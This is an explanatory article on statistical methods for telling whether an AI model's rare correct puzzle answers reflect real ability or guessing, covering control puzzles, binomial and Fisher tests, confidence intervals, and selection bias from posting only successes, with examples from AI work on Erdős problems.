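The control prompt should say plainly that the question is missing and that the model must answer anyway. *What Claude Saw Below* describes how Reddit users sent Claude the words "see the below —" with nothing after them, and some got replies to questions they had never asked. When the article's author tried it, Claude at first replied that nothing had arrived. A control run that ends this way doesn't show what the model would have guessed, so it should not count as a wrong answer. If 60 of 100 runs end in a refusal and 2 give the target answer, the guess rate among actual answers is 2 in 40, or 5%, not 2%.

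A gentler option is to show the whole puzzle but demand an instant answer, with no written reasoning. The model can still use the wording and the type of puzzle, as it presumably does when it guesses in an ordinary attempt. This method likely overestimates g, because a strong model can do some of the work without writing it down, and one that remembers the answer can give it at once. With a model such as GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning users cannot turn off, the tester can only choose the lowest reasoning setting and ask for a short reply.

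#### Control puzzles

A *control puzzle* looks the same as the original but lacks its key information, so only guessing can produce the target answer. If the puzzle is a coded message, the tester can replace the code with the same number of random letters. In a logic puzzle, the tester can alter the clues so that they fit several answers equally well. For a message hidden in an image, the tester can use an image of the same size with no hidden message.

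Suppose a tester gives a model an image of pure noise, and the model replies that the hidden message is "I LOVE YOU". That is one of the likelier messages for someone to hide in a noisy picture, and if someone had hidden it, the same reply would look like impressive vision. A single run would show what a guess can look like, but to estimate how often the model makes that guess, the tester would have to run many noise images and count the replies with the same words.

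How much information a tester should remove depends on the kind of guessing they suspect. Suppose a puzzle has three easy clues that leave 13 possible answers and a hard fourth clue that singles out one. A model that uses the easy clues and then picks at random will be right 7.7% of the time. If the tester removes all four clues, the model may give the target answer in only 1 run in 500, so its 3 successes in 40 runs on the original puzzle will look like real solutions. If the tester removes only the fourth clue, the model still narrows the field to 13 and hits the target at its usual rate, which exposes the guessing. Removing only the hardest step therefore catches guesses that follow partial work, which removing everything would miss. It is usually the better test for a puzzle that people find interesting because of one difficult step.

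A tester should also check that the control puzzle doesn't look broken. A model that notices contradictory clues may use its reply to explain the contradiction, which it would not do when stuck on the original. Several different controls are better than one, since a particular string of random letters or a particular altered clue may make the target answer more or less likely.

#### Looking at the other answers

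A tester could also give the model a hundred unrelated puzzles of the same format, none of which has the target as its answer, and count how often the model gives the target anyway. If it answers "12" to 6 of them, it tends to guess "12", and a few correct answers of "12" may be luck. This works best when the other puzzles are about as hard as the original, because a model that can solve them all won't need to guess.

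The 37 failures provide similar information without extra work. If they are spread over a dozen plausible answers that each appear two to four times, the correct answer, which appears three times, looks like one more candidate. It stands out more if 35 of the 37 failures come from the same tempting mistake. Even then, the three successes might come from a second mistake that happens to lead to the right answer.

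#### From the control rate to g

A control run measures how often the model gives the right answer when it cannot solve the puzzle. This is slightly different from g, which is a share of all attempts, including those that solve the puzzle. Wang and colleagues split the success rate in a way that connects the two. If s is the probability that an attempt solves the puzzle, and c is the probability of being right when it does not, then

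p = s + (1 − s) × c

and the second term is g, provided that recall plays no part. Solving for s gives

s = (p − c) / (1 − c)

which has the same form as normalised coverage, with the control rate in the place of the list. If p is 7.5% and the control puzzles give c = 5%, then s is about 2.6% and g about 4.9%. When solutions are this rare, g and c are so close that the difference can be ignored.

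A more serious worry is that when a model fails to solve the real puzzle, it may not guess the way it does on the control. It may instead reason plausibly but mistakenly to a confident wrong answer and never guess at all. The control rate would then overstate g and make the model look less able than it is. The number of control runs also matters, because with a 5% guess rate, a dozen runs would produce no correct guesses more than half the time.

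### Answers that nobody can guess

Sometimes a simpler solution is to ask for a longer answer. A well-known riddle describes five houses in a row, whose owners differ in nationality, drink, pet and so on, and asks who owns the fish. There are five owners, so a blind guess is right 20% of the time. If the question asks instead for the full table, with five kinds of facts assigned to five houses, there are 120⁵, or about 25 billion, possible answers. The clues and the work are the same, but a lucky guess is no longer a realistic explanation for a correct answer. The chatbot could still be recalling the answer, since the riddle is all over the internet along with its solution, so the tester would also have to change the clues.

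A large crossword is just as hard to complete by luck. If the entries were independent, even a solver with a 90% chance of getting each one right would complete a grid of 150 entries only about once in seven million tries. Because the entries cross, they are not independent, but a wrong word also tends to spoil its neighbours. In July 2026, the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI's newest model just solved a crossword with zero clues* reported what sounds like an even harder feat.

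If the task is only to fill a crossword grid without clues, any set of real words that cross correctly is a solution, and a big grid may well have many. A model that produces one has solved the task, and anyone with a dictionary can check it. But if the model produced exactly the words the setter had chosen, and nothing in the grid singled them out, the most likely explanation would be that it had seen the published solution. It is therefore worth checking whether the filled grid was already online before drawing conclusions from it.

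Mazes are easier to judge. Math Misery?'s *Can your AI solve this HexSum (5, 20) Maze puzzle?* (2026) sets a maze on a honeycomb of 91 numbered cells. The solver must enter at one corner, leave at another, pass through every cell except the centre exactly once, and divide the route into stretches that each add up to 20. The numbers outside the centre add up to 600, so a solution has exactly 30 stretches. Anyone can check a proposed route with a pencil. If the route offered a choice of two directions at only half of its 90 cells, there would be about 35 trillion routes, and nearly all of them would skip some cells or fail to divide into stretches of 20.

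Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program that searched for a route and returned a valid one. ChatGPT gave up, probably because it ran out of time, according to the blog's author, Manan Shah. Claude's single success is enough to rule out luck without repeating the run 40 times, although it doesn't show how often Claude would succeed again. Recall is also easy to rule out, because the game's website generates new mazes on request, and a new maze has no published solution to remember. However, the success belongs to Claude and its code tool together.

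Computer-checked proofs are the clearest case of answers that are hard to reach by guessing. A coin flip would be right half the time about whether a mathematical conjecture is true. But if a model must also supply a formal proof, a program called a proof checker rejects any step that does not follow from the ones before it, so a string of lucky guesses would not pass. Recall is harder to rule out, because an obscure paper may already contain the argument, so someone would have to search the literature before crediting the model with finding it.

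## What three successes in forty attempts can show

When a puzzle has a short answer, one success can't rule out luck, so people have to count successes over repeated attempts. In the invented case, the chatbot was right in 3 of 40 fresh attempts, not counting the run the user posted. That is enough to roughly estimate the success rate, p. Whether it is enough to rule out guessing depends mostly on the guess rate, g, which takes more work to measure.

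### The success rates that fit the count

If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, and no attempt affects another, the probability of exactly k successes in n attempts is

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed. For 3 successes in 40 there are 9,880 ways. A model with p = 7.5% gets exactly three right 23% of the time, but a model with p = 4% does so 14% of the time and one with p = 15% does so 8% of the time. The count fits all three fairly well.

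A 95% confidence interval gives the range of values for p that are plausible given the result. Clopper and Pearson's exact method, published in 1934, sets the lower limit at the value of p that would give three or more successes a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit at the value that would give three or fewer a 2.5% chance. For 3 successes in 40 attempts, the interval runs from 1.6% to 20.4%, so the model might succeed as rarely as once in 60 attempts or as often as once in five.

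The error bar most people learn first is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed success rate and n is the number of attempts. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Three successes in 40 attempts are too few for the bell curve to fit well, and the formula gives a lower limit below zero. After 40 failures in 40 attempts, it gives an interval with no width, as if the model could never succeed.

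| Method | 95% interval for 3 in 40 | 95% interval for 0 in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-curve formula | −0.7% to 15.7% | 0% to 0% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 1.6% to 20.4% | 0% to 8.8% |
| Wilson | 2.6% to 19.9% | 0% to 8.8% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 2.7% to 19.9% | 0.1% to 8.6% |

The Wilson interval also uses the bell curve, but its spread is calculated from each candidate value of p instead of from the observed rate. The Bayesian interval is calculated by assuming that every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, then updating on the results.

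*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compared these methods on 80,000 simulated sets of results with known success rates. Even with 100 results per set, the bell-curve formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The exact intervals were reliable but wider than necessary. The paper recommends the Wilson or the Bayesian interval.

More recent simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also favour Wilson for 15 to 100 right-or-wrong results. Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15. Arawjo also warns against using the bootstrap below 100 results. The bootstrap draws new samples from the results, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the average varies. If all 40 results are failures, every new sample is also 40 failures, so the bootstrap, like the bell-curve formula, shows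 no uncertainty.

The job-search company Indeed recommended a version of the bootstrap in a 2026 post on its engineering blog. The method worked well in its simulations, which had 100 to 400 different questions and a model that was right 70% of the time. This version resamples whole questions, each with all its runs. With a single puzzle, though, there is only one question to draw, so every sample would be identical and the interval would again have no width.

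The choice between the exact, Wilson and Bayesian intervals makes little difference for reporting p, but it can matter when the guess rate g is close to the lower limit. A guess rate of 2% lies inside the exact interval and outside the other two, so testing for guessing directly is safer.

### How often guessing would do as well

The binomial test asks how often a model that only guesses would get at least as many right. The answer is called a p-value (no relation to the success rate p). For 3 successes in 40:

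| Guess rate g | Correct guesses expected in 40 | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.02 | about 1 in 800,000 |
| 1% | 0.4 | 0.7% |
| 2% | 0.8 | 4.6% |
| 5% | 2 | 32% |
| 7.7% (1 in 13) | 3.1 | 60% |

By the usual convention, a chance below 5% counts as evidence against guessing. Three successes are overwhelming evidence against guessing at the top of the table but no evidence at the bottom. The 0.05% and 5% rows match the earlier example of a model that rarely guesses 847 and often guesses 12.

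The number of successes matters too, but how many are needed to make luck an unlikely explanation depends on the guess rate, g. If g is 0.05%, the chance of getting even one success in 40 attempts by luck is below 5%. If g is 1%, it takes three successes for that chance to fall below 5%, and if g is 5%, it takes five. People who disagree about whether 3 in 40 is "a lot" are probably assuming different values of g.

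The 0.7% in the table is the probability of getting three or more right *if* the model was guessing, not the probability that the model was guessing. To calculate the second probability, we would also need to know how likely the model was to solve such a puzzle in the first place.

### How many control runs it takes

The table treats g as known, but in practice testers estimate it from experiments such as control puzzles, and those estimates are uncertain. For example, if a tester makes 40 attempts on a control puzzle and never gets the target answer, that does not establish that g is practically zero.

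A rule of thumb called the rule of three shows why that goes too far. If an event has probability c, the chance of never seeing it in n tries is (1 − c)^n. To find the largest c that is still plausible, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − c)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − c) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small c, ln(1 − c) is roughly −c, so c ≈ 3/n. Forty clean control runs are therefore consistent with a guess rate of up to about 3/40, or 7.5%. The exact calculation gives 7.2%. (The 8.8% in the earlier table is higher because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% at each end.) A model with g = 7.2% would get three or more right in 40 attempts 56% of the time, so a clean control of this size can't rule out that all three successes were guesses.

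The rule is common in medicine, where researchers need to draw conclusions about side effects that nobody in a trial had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in the medical literature to 1975 and reports that drug regulators require it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. For a chatbot, this means excluding control runs that ended in a refusal.

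Fisher's exact test compares the two sets of runs directly. There were 3 successes among 80 runs, 40 on the puzzle and 40 on the control. If the key information made no difference, any three of the 80 runs were equally likely to be the successful ones, and the chance that all three were attempts on the real puzzle is

(40/80) × (39/79) × (38/78) ≈ 0.12

A difference this large would turn up by luck about one time in eight. If there were 67 control runs with no successes, that probability would fall just below 5%, and with 300 it would be 0.15%. Even if one of the 300 control runs succeeded, the probability would be about 0.6%.

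When the model has zero successes on the comparison puzzle, we can't calculate how many times more often it succeeds on the real one, because that would mean dividing by zero. But *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* argues that researchers are wrong to treat such data as uninformative: if no patients taking a drug have a side effect and a fair number of those not taking it do, that is clear evidence that the drug protects against it.

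Bowyer and colleagues consider Fisher's test too cautious for small samples. They cite Altham's 1969 result that the test matches a Bayesian calculation with extreme priors, which here would assume that the model always hits the target on the control and never on the real puzzle. With the uniform priors they prefer, 3 in 40 against 0 in 40 gives a 94% probability that the model does better on the real puzzle. That sounds more encouraging than the p-value of 0.12 from Fisher's test, but the two numbers measure different things. With no hits in 300 control runs, the probability rises to 99.98%, and the choice of method hardly matters.

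A tester who can do 100 more runs would probably do better to use them on the control. If none of them hits the target, Fisher's p-value falls from 0.12 to 0.01. If the tester uses them on the real puzzle instead, and the model keeps succeeding 7.5% of the time, the p-value will still be between 0.05 and 0.08. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes a formal way to make such choices. It treats each prompt's success rate as uncertain and uses the results so far to choose which prompt to run next.

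### Comparing guessing with solving

A p-value is calculated assuming only guessing. A result that is unlikely under guessing can also be unlikely under the alternative, so it is useful to compare the two with a *likelihood ratio*, which divides the probability of the result under one explanation by its probability under the other. If g is 1%, a guesser gets exactly three right in 40 with probability 0.68%. The probability under the alternative is less obvious, because "the model sometimes solves the puzzle" doesn't specify a success rate.

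One option is to use the best-fitting success rate, 7.5%. The probability of exactly three successes is then 23.3%, and the ratio is 23.3/0.68, or about 34 to 1 against guessing. Another option is to average over all possible success rates, treating them as equally likely. Every count from 0 to 40 then has the same probability, 1/41 or about 2.4%, and the ratio is only about 3.6 to 1.

The gap is large because the 7.5% rate was chosen after seeing the result, while the uniform prior spreads its weight evenly over all possible success rates. Half of that weight falls on rates above 50%, which make three successes in 40 practically impossible. No rate fits the result better than 7.5%, so 34 is an upper limit on the strength of the evidence against a 1% guess rate, whatever we assume about how often the model solves the puzzle.

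The ratio of 3.6 may understate the evidence for real ability, though it is not a lower limit. Few people who have heard that a model rarely repeats an answer would expect it to succeed 80% of the time. If we spread the prior evenly from 0% to 20% instead, the ratio rises to about 17. But we chose 20% after seeing the data, which is a milder form of the same hindsight.

| Guess rate g | Ratio against best-fitting rate | Ratio against uniform prior |
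|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34 | 3.6 |
| 2% | 6.2 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 1.3 | 0.13 |

A ratio below 1 favours guessing. At g = 2% the binomial test gives 4.6%, which many researchers would report as significant evidence against guessing, while the ratio under a uniform prior slightly favours guessing. Both calculations are correct. They disagree because three successes are more than a model with a 2% guess rate would usually get, but far fewer than we would expect from a model whose success rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

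To turn a likelihood ratio into a probability, we multiply it by the odds we would have given before seeing the attempts, then convert the resulting odds. Suppose g is 1% and someone thought solving and guessing equally likely. With a ratio of 3.6, they would now put the probability that the model sometimes solves the puzzle at 78%. A sceptic who gave odds of only 1 to 10, because no similar model had solved the puzzle, would put it at 26%. With the ratio of 17, the sceptic would put it at 64%.

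A less arbitrary prior could come from the model's record on other problems. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) estimates how success rates are spread across a set of problems from as few as five attempts on each, then uses that spread to predict results over many more attempts. On 3,600 science questions, its predictions for 60 attempts were off by 1.4 percentage points on average. Treating each question's observed rate as its true rate gave an average error of 13.7 points. A tester could use the same idea on a few dozen similar puzzles, but would have to judge which puzzles are similar enough, and Bowyer and colleagues warn that a badly chosen prior introduces its own bias.

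### Correcting the success rate for guesses

Even if some of the successes were real solutions, others may have been guesses. The formula from the previous section estimates s, the share of attempts that solve the puzzle:

s = (p − g) / (1 − g)

Here g stands in for the control rate c, since the two are almost equal when solutions are rare. Examiners call this the correction for guessing. On a multiple-choice test with n options, g is 1/n, and the correction deducts 1/(n − 1) of a mark for each wrong answer. *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification* uses the example of five-option medical exams, where a wrong answer loses a quarter of a mark because there was probably one lucky guess for every four wrong ones.

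A guess rate g of 5% is like guessing at random among 20 options, so we subtract 1/19 of a success for each of the chatbot's 37 wrong answers. This removes an estimated 1.9 lucky guesses from the three successes and leaves about one real solution in 40 attempts, or s = 2.6%. If g is 1%, we subtract only 0.4 and s is 6.6%. If g is 7.7%, we subtract slightly more than three, and the estimate of s falls just below zero.

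These estimates are no more precise than the count they are based on. Even if we knew that g was 1%, the exact interval for p would give an interval for s from 0.6% to 19.6%. Any uncertainty about g would widen the interval for s.

The formula also assumes that each attempt is either a real solution or a blind guess. According to *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, critics have objected to this assumption since the original correction appeared in 1920, because most examinees have some relevant knowledge. A student who can rule out three of five options guesses right half the time, so the standard deduction still leaves them with credit for answers they guessed.

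The same goes for the model that uses the easy clues to narrow the puzzle to 13 candidates. With the 0.2% guess rate from a control that removes all the clues, the formula gives s = 7.3%, even though the model never solved the puzzle. The estimate can also be too low if the model reasons its way to wrong answers instead of guessing.

### What the wrong answers add

The model's 37 wrong answers can help to tell these cases apart. Suppose first that all 37 are different, while the correct answer appears three times. A model picking evenly from 13 candidates could not produce 37 different wrong answers. To do so even 5% of the time, it would need about 235 candidates, which makes the guess rate at most about 0.4%. At that rate, it would hit the correct answer three or more times in 40 tries only about once in 1,500 sets of 40. Something seems to be drawing the model to the correct answer. That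 answer could be one, such as 12, that the model tends to give whatever the puzzle, which control puzzles can check.

Now suppose that 15 of the 37 failures give the same wrong answer. Most of the model's repeated answers are then wrong, so getting the correct answer three times is less impressive in itself. Someone who didn't know the solution and chose the most common answer would choose the wrong one.

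Models often repeat wrong answers. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, asked several open models the same four-option questions ten times each. At a low temperature, Llama-3.3-70B gave the same wrong answer at least nine times out of ten on 18% of the questions. That model is old, and four-option questions have only three possible wrong answers, but the result is a good reason not to treat consistency as a sign that a model has solved the problem.

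The 15 identical wrong answers can also count in the model's favour. If they all came from following the same tempting mistake to the end, none of them was a guess, and only the other 25 attempts could have included lucky guesses. If a guess is right 5% of the time, the chance of three or more correct answers is 13% in 25 attempts, compared with 32% in 40. This is still weak evidence, and it depends on reading the reasoning to confirm that the 15 attempts made the same mistake.

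### When the attempts are not independent

These calculations all assume that the attempts are independent and share one success rate. Fresh sessions with the same model, prompt and settings come close to meeting both assumptions, provided nothing carries over through caching or stored state. A service that saves a reply and sends it again would turn one success into several.

Retries in one conversation clearly break the assumption, because the model can see its earlier answers. Suppose the 40 replies came from ten conversations with four replies each, and all three correct ones were in the same conversation. The model may have guessed correctly once and then repeated its answer. In that case, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one lucky conversation in ten, which is 9.6% with a 1% guess rate, compared with 0.7% in the earlier table.

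Retries can also make guessing more successful. If the user keeps replying that the answer is wrong, a model with 13 candidates can rule out the ones it has tried. After ten tries, it has a 77% chance of having guessed the correct one, compared with 55% across ten fresh sessions.

Using the same prompt for all forty attempts creates a subtler problem. The attempts can be independent and give a fair estimate of p for that wording, but they are much weaker evidence of how well the model does on the puzzle across different wordings. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 summary of work by the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction between accuracy on the questions in a test and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. It advises evaluators to state which they mean and what they are assuming.

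Using several wordings helps, but attempts with the same wording then tend to succeed or fail together. Indeed gives a formula for the equivalent problem of repeated runs on the same questions. Applied to four wordings with ten attempts each, it makes the 40 attempts worth

40 / (1 + 9ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between wordings. If ρ is 0.2, the 40 attempts are worth about 14. Indeed's estimates of ρ for questions in a standard test ranged from about 0 to 0.9, and at 0.9 the 40 attempts would be worth only four or five. More attempts per wording would add very little, and the tester should try more wordings instead.

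A tester can easily check which wordings produced the successes. If wording made no difference, all three successes would come from just one of the four wordings only 4.9% of the time. A tester who sees this has some reason to think that wording matters, and should run that wording again on its own. Tironi and colleagues model each wording with its own success rate and estimate how much the rates vary, but their method still assumes that attempts with the same wording are independent.

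Changes of model cause a similar problem. If 20 people used a version that solves the puzzle 15% of the time and 20 used one that can't solve it at all, the expected count is three in 40, and the average of 7.5% describes neither version. The replicators probably couldn't detect this from the results either, because Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.12 even if all three successes came from the first group. They may not know that they used different versions. Blackwell and colleagues note that some interfaces can update automatically.

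### How many attempts would be enough

Suppose a tester knows that g is 1% and wants to know whether a model's success rate is 5%. In 40 attempts, the model needs at least three successes before the probability of getting that many by guessing falls below 5%. A model with a true success rate of 5% gets three or more only 32% of the time, so the test would miss it about two times in three. Fewer than three successes in 40 attempts is therefore weak evidence that a model can't solve a puzzle.

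A tester can use the binomial formula to calculate how many attempts are enough to tell a guesser from the 5% model. If passing requires at least four successes in 110 attempts, a guesser passes 2.5% of the time and the 5% model passes 81% of the time. With 132 attempts, these rates rise to 4.4% and 90%. A tester who also has to measure g needs well over 200 attempts on the puzzle and about as many on the control.

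The number of attempts needed rises quickly as the two rates get closer. A tester would need more than 500 attempts to tell a success rate of 7.5% from a guess rate of 5%, even if g were known exactly. It would be far easier to change the puzzle to one with a longer answer and a much lower guess rate.

The tester should also decide before starting when to stop. If the tester checks the binomial test after every attempt and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 5%, a model with a 1% guess rate would pass within the first 82 attempts about 11% of the time, more than twice the intended error rate. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends continuing until the interval reaches a width chosen in advance, regardless of whether the results suggest ability. For a success rate near 7.5%, narrowing the 95% interval to ten percentage points takes about 110 attempts.

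## How posting only the successes distorts the evidence

The people who ran the 40 fresh attempts reported every result, while the user who started the argument posted a single run because it had succeeded. The screenshot's value as evidence depends mainly on how many other people had given the chatbot the same puzzle, got a wrong answer and didn't post it, and nobody knows that number.

### What a posted success is worth

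Suppose 200 people each try the puzzle once, and anyone who gets the correct answer posts it. If the model only guesses, with a guess rate g of 1%, the chance that at least one of them has a success to post is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If the model solves the puzzle half the time, at least one success among the 200 is practically certain, compared with a probability of 0.87 if it is guessing. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/0.87, or about 1.15 to 1 in favour of solving. A reader who thought the two explanations equally likely should move from 50% to 54%.

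Now suppose one person announces in advance that they will run the puzzle once and post the result either way. The chance of a success is then 50% if the model solves the puzzle half the time and 1% if it guesses. The ratio is 50 to 1, so the same reader should now be 98% confident that the model isn't just guessing, although the two screenshots may look identical.

| People who try once each | Chance of at least one lucky success | Ratio in favour of "solves it half the time" |
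|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10 |
| 50 | 39% | 2.5 |
| 200 | 87% | 1.15 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 1.00 |

Readers don't know how many people tried, and not everyone who gets the right answer posts it. If only one successful user in ten posts, 200 people with a guessing model produce at least one post 18% of the time, and the ratio rises to about 5.5 to 1 in favor of real ability. But the lack of other posts is also evidence. A model that solves the puzzle half the time would give about 100 of the 200 people the right answer, and about ten of them would post it. Exactly one post is over 400 times more likely if the model is guessing. The real figure would be lower, because people look at what others have posted first, and a second screenshot of the same answer gets little attention.

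The guess rate matters as much as the size of the crowd. For a hard-to-guess answer such as 847, with a guess rate (g) of 0.05%, the ratio with 200 people is still about 10 to 1 in favor of real ability. For an answer that nobody can realistically guess, such as a computer-checked proof, no plausible crowd is big enough to make luck a good explanation.

### Why the posted run stays out of the count

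A run that someone posted because it succeeded could not have been a failure, so it can't be used to estimate how often the model fails. Adding it to the 40 replications would turn 3 in 40 into 4 in 41 and raise the estimated success rate from 7.5% to 9.8%. It would distort the test for guessing even more. With g at 1%, a guesser gets three or more right in 40 attempts 0.7% of the time, but four or more in 41 less than 0.1% of the time, so the evidence against guessing would look about ten times stronger.

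The same selection makes success rates fall on replication. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 puzzles and a 1% chance of guessing the answer to each of another 900. If people try every puzzle once, they get about 50 successes from the first group and 9 from the second, and post all 59. When others rerun those 59 puzzles, they should get 50 × 0.5 + 9 × 0.01, or about 25 successes. The rate drops from 100% to 43%, even though the model hasn't changed. In general, if p is the model's chance of getting a given puzzle right on one try, the expected rate on replication is the sum of p² over all the puzzles divided by the sum of p.

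A model with real but unreliable ability will also score lower on replication, so a drop doesn't show that the first success was luck. A better test is whether the new rate stays above the guess rate. In the example, 43% is also far higher than the 5.9% average over all 1,000 puzzles, because the posted puzzles include a higher proportion that the model can do.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested AI models on 68 open conjectures, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Guessing played no part, because a program called Lean had to accept each proof or disproof. In a first run of one attempt per conjecture, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved three, one of them over the $300 budget. It succeeded in nine of 11 further attempts on those three, with varying budgets and set-ups. It also proved two other conjectures, each in one of three attempts.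 Leaving out the success that drew attention to each of those two gives 0 in 2, even though the model had certainly found a proof.

Rerunning a prompt can change how we interpret the first answer. The GDELT Project's *AGI & LLM Reasoning* reports that a model described a still from a Russian news programme and connected it to "Bolshaya igra", or the Great Game, a supposed theory of Russia's long struggle with the West. A researcher took this as a glimmer of human-like intelligence. On a second run, the model described "Bolshaya igra" as an organisation with a website, and on a third it correctly gave it as the name of the television show.

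The GDELT Project recommends doing three to five fresh runs and crediting a model with a capability only if most of them succeed. This would catch many flukes, but it would also reject nearly every model that solves a puzzle only occasionally. A model with a 7.5% success rate has only a 0.4% chance of getting at least three of five runs right.

### Stopping at the first success

Many people don't decide on a number of attempts beforehand. They keep trying until the model gets the answer and then post, perhaps adding that it took N tries. The obvious estimate of the success rate is then 1/N, which is too high on average. The first success comes on try N with probability p(1 − p)^(N−1), so the average of 1/N is

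Σ (1/N) × p(1 − p)^(N−1) = p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

where the sum runs over every possible N. For p = 1% this is 0.01 × 4.605 / 0.99, or about 4.7%, nearly five times the true rate. About half of the error comes from the lucky 3% of users who succeed on the first, second or third try and report 100%, 50% or 33%. The median user needs 69 tries and reports 1.4%, which is much closer.

Few people would try 69 times. If everyone gives up after ten tries, about 10% of users succeed and report success rates that average 30%, while the other 90% report nothing. Even if every successful user accurately reports the number of tries, a reader who sees only their posts will think the model is about 30 times better than it is.

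Someone who plans to stop after a set number of successes can correct for this by aiming for at least two and leaving out the last attempt. If the third success comes on attempt N, the estimated success rate is 2/(N − 1), which is right on average. The last attempt is left out because, much like the posted run, it was certain to be a success.

### Choosing among puzzles, prompts and models

One person who posts only successes can distort the evidence just as a crowd can. A user who tries 20 puzzles, each in five wordings on four models, makes 400 attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being right by luck, the chance of at least one lucky success is 98%. The user can then truthfully report that the model got this puzzle right the first time, because that combination of puzzle, wording and model was tried only once.

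Searching like this is a sensible way to find a prompt that works, but the success that led the user to choose it shouldn't count as evidence that it works. The user should run the chosen combination again in new sessions and count only those results.

People who tested for extrasensory perception (ESP) faced the same problem long before chatbots. In a typical experiment, one person looked at or thought of a card and another tried to name it. Diaconis (1978), drawing on experience as a statistician and professional magician, reviews ESP experiments in *Statistical Problems in ESP Research*. One experiment, by Soal and Bateman, at first showed nothing beyond chance. Years later, the experimenters noticed that the subject seemed to be naming the card two places further down the deck, so they reanalysed the old data and collected new data to test the idea. Diaconis considers that procedure acceptable,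 though critics have questioned the records.

A young man known as B.D. was less careful. At a Harvard demonstration in 1972, onlookers shuffled a red deck and a blue deck and named two cards, the ace of spades and the three of hearts. They turned over cards from both decks together until the three of hearts appeared in the red deck. B.D. shouted "Fourteen", and the fourteenth card further down in the blue deck was that deck's three of hearts.

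Diaconis lists other results that would have impressed the audience just as much. The two threes might have turned up together, or the two aces, or one of each. The match might have come on the fifteenth card, or that card might have been the ace. The chance of some success, counting all of these, was greater than one in eight. Diaconis calls this exploiting multiple end points. A user who hasn't decided what counts as correct can similarly give a chatbot credit for a nearby number or for "the right idea".

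The audience also excused B.D.'s misses, and to most of them the misses made the powers seem more real. Diaconis, who also saw B.D. use sleight of hand, rejected the claims completely. Magicians also investigated another supposed psychic, Ted Serios. During that inquiry, a psychologist asked Diaconis whether it wouldn't be enough if Serios were genuine 10% of the time. A 10% success rate might well be enough to show real ability in a chatbot, provided that someone had counted the failures and knew how often guessing would succeed.

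The psychologist Robert Rosenthal gave this kind of selection its best-known name in 1979, in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*. In the extreme case, journals publish the 5% of studies that reach statistical significance by luck, while the other 95% stay in researchers' file drawers. Rosenthal couldn't see the unpublished studies, but he proposed calculating how many unpublished null results would overturn a published finding.

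The same idea applies to a screenshot of one correct answer. If the guess rate is 1%, a single success looks significant at the usual 5% level. Five unreported failures would be enough to undo that, because the chance of at least one lucky hit in six attempts is 5.9%. If the guess rate is 0.05%, it would take about a hundred unreported failures. Readers may not know how many failures went unreported, but they can usually judge whether a given number is plausible, and both five and a hundred are plausible for a puzzle that spread on social media.

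### Failures missing from mathematics

AI companies and their users have applied models to hundreds of open mathematical problems, and the successes have made news. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warned on the social network Mastodon in January that people whose AI tools make no progress on a problem have little reason to report it, and that such reports are less likely to go viral. Tao praised *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a database by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven that also records failures. The database put the true success rate on open Erdős problems at one or two per cent. With over 600 problems open, that rate was still enough to produce an impressive list of solutions, mostly to easier problems. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) quoted Tao describing "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

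Most announcements left out the failures, but Google DeepMind reported them. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running an AI agent on 700 open Erdős problems. An automatic check kept 212 of its answers, and human experts could clearly grade 200 of those. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Of the 63, 50 answered a misreading of the question and 13 answered what Erdős had meant to ask. Only 5 of those 13 appeared to be new.

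The project's success rate was 31.5% if we count technically correct answers among the 200, 6.5% if we count only the meaningful ones, and 1.9% if we divide the meaningful ones by all 700 problems. Readers could not have worked out any of these rates from an announcement of "13 Erdős problems" alone. On Tao's advice, Feng and colleagues reported the full figures prominently. Their count of new solutions was once nine, but it fell as they searched the literature.

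These rates are now out of date. Adamczewski and Bloom chose their 68 conjectures in August 2026 from among the hardest and most interesting still open. By October 29, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page listed 17 as solved, many of them in an OpenAI release of over 700 proofs that month. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". The 17 solutions show that the models have improved, but they don't give a success rate because they come from everyone's attempts combined.

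Laboratories now disclose their failures in some projects and omit them in others. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* presented its model's attempts at all ten problems in First Proof, a set of research questions whose contributors had kept the solutions offline. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, at least five attempts were likely correct, and OpenAI conceded that one it had been confident about was wrong.

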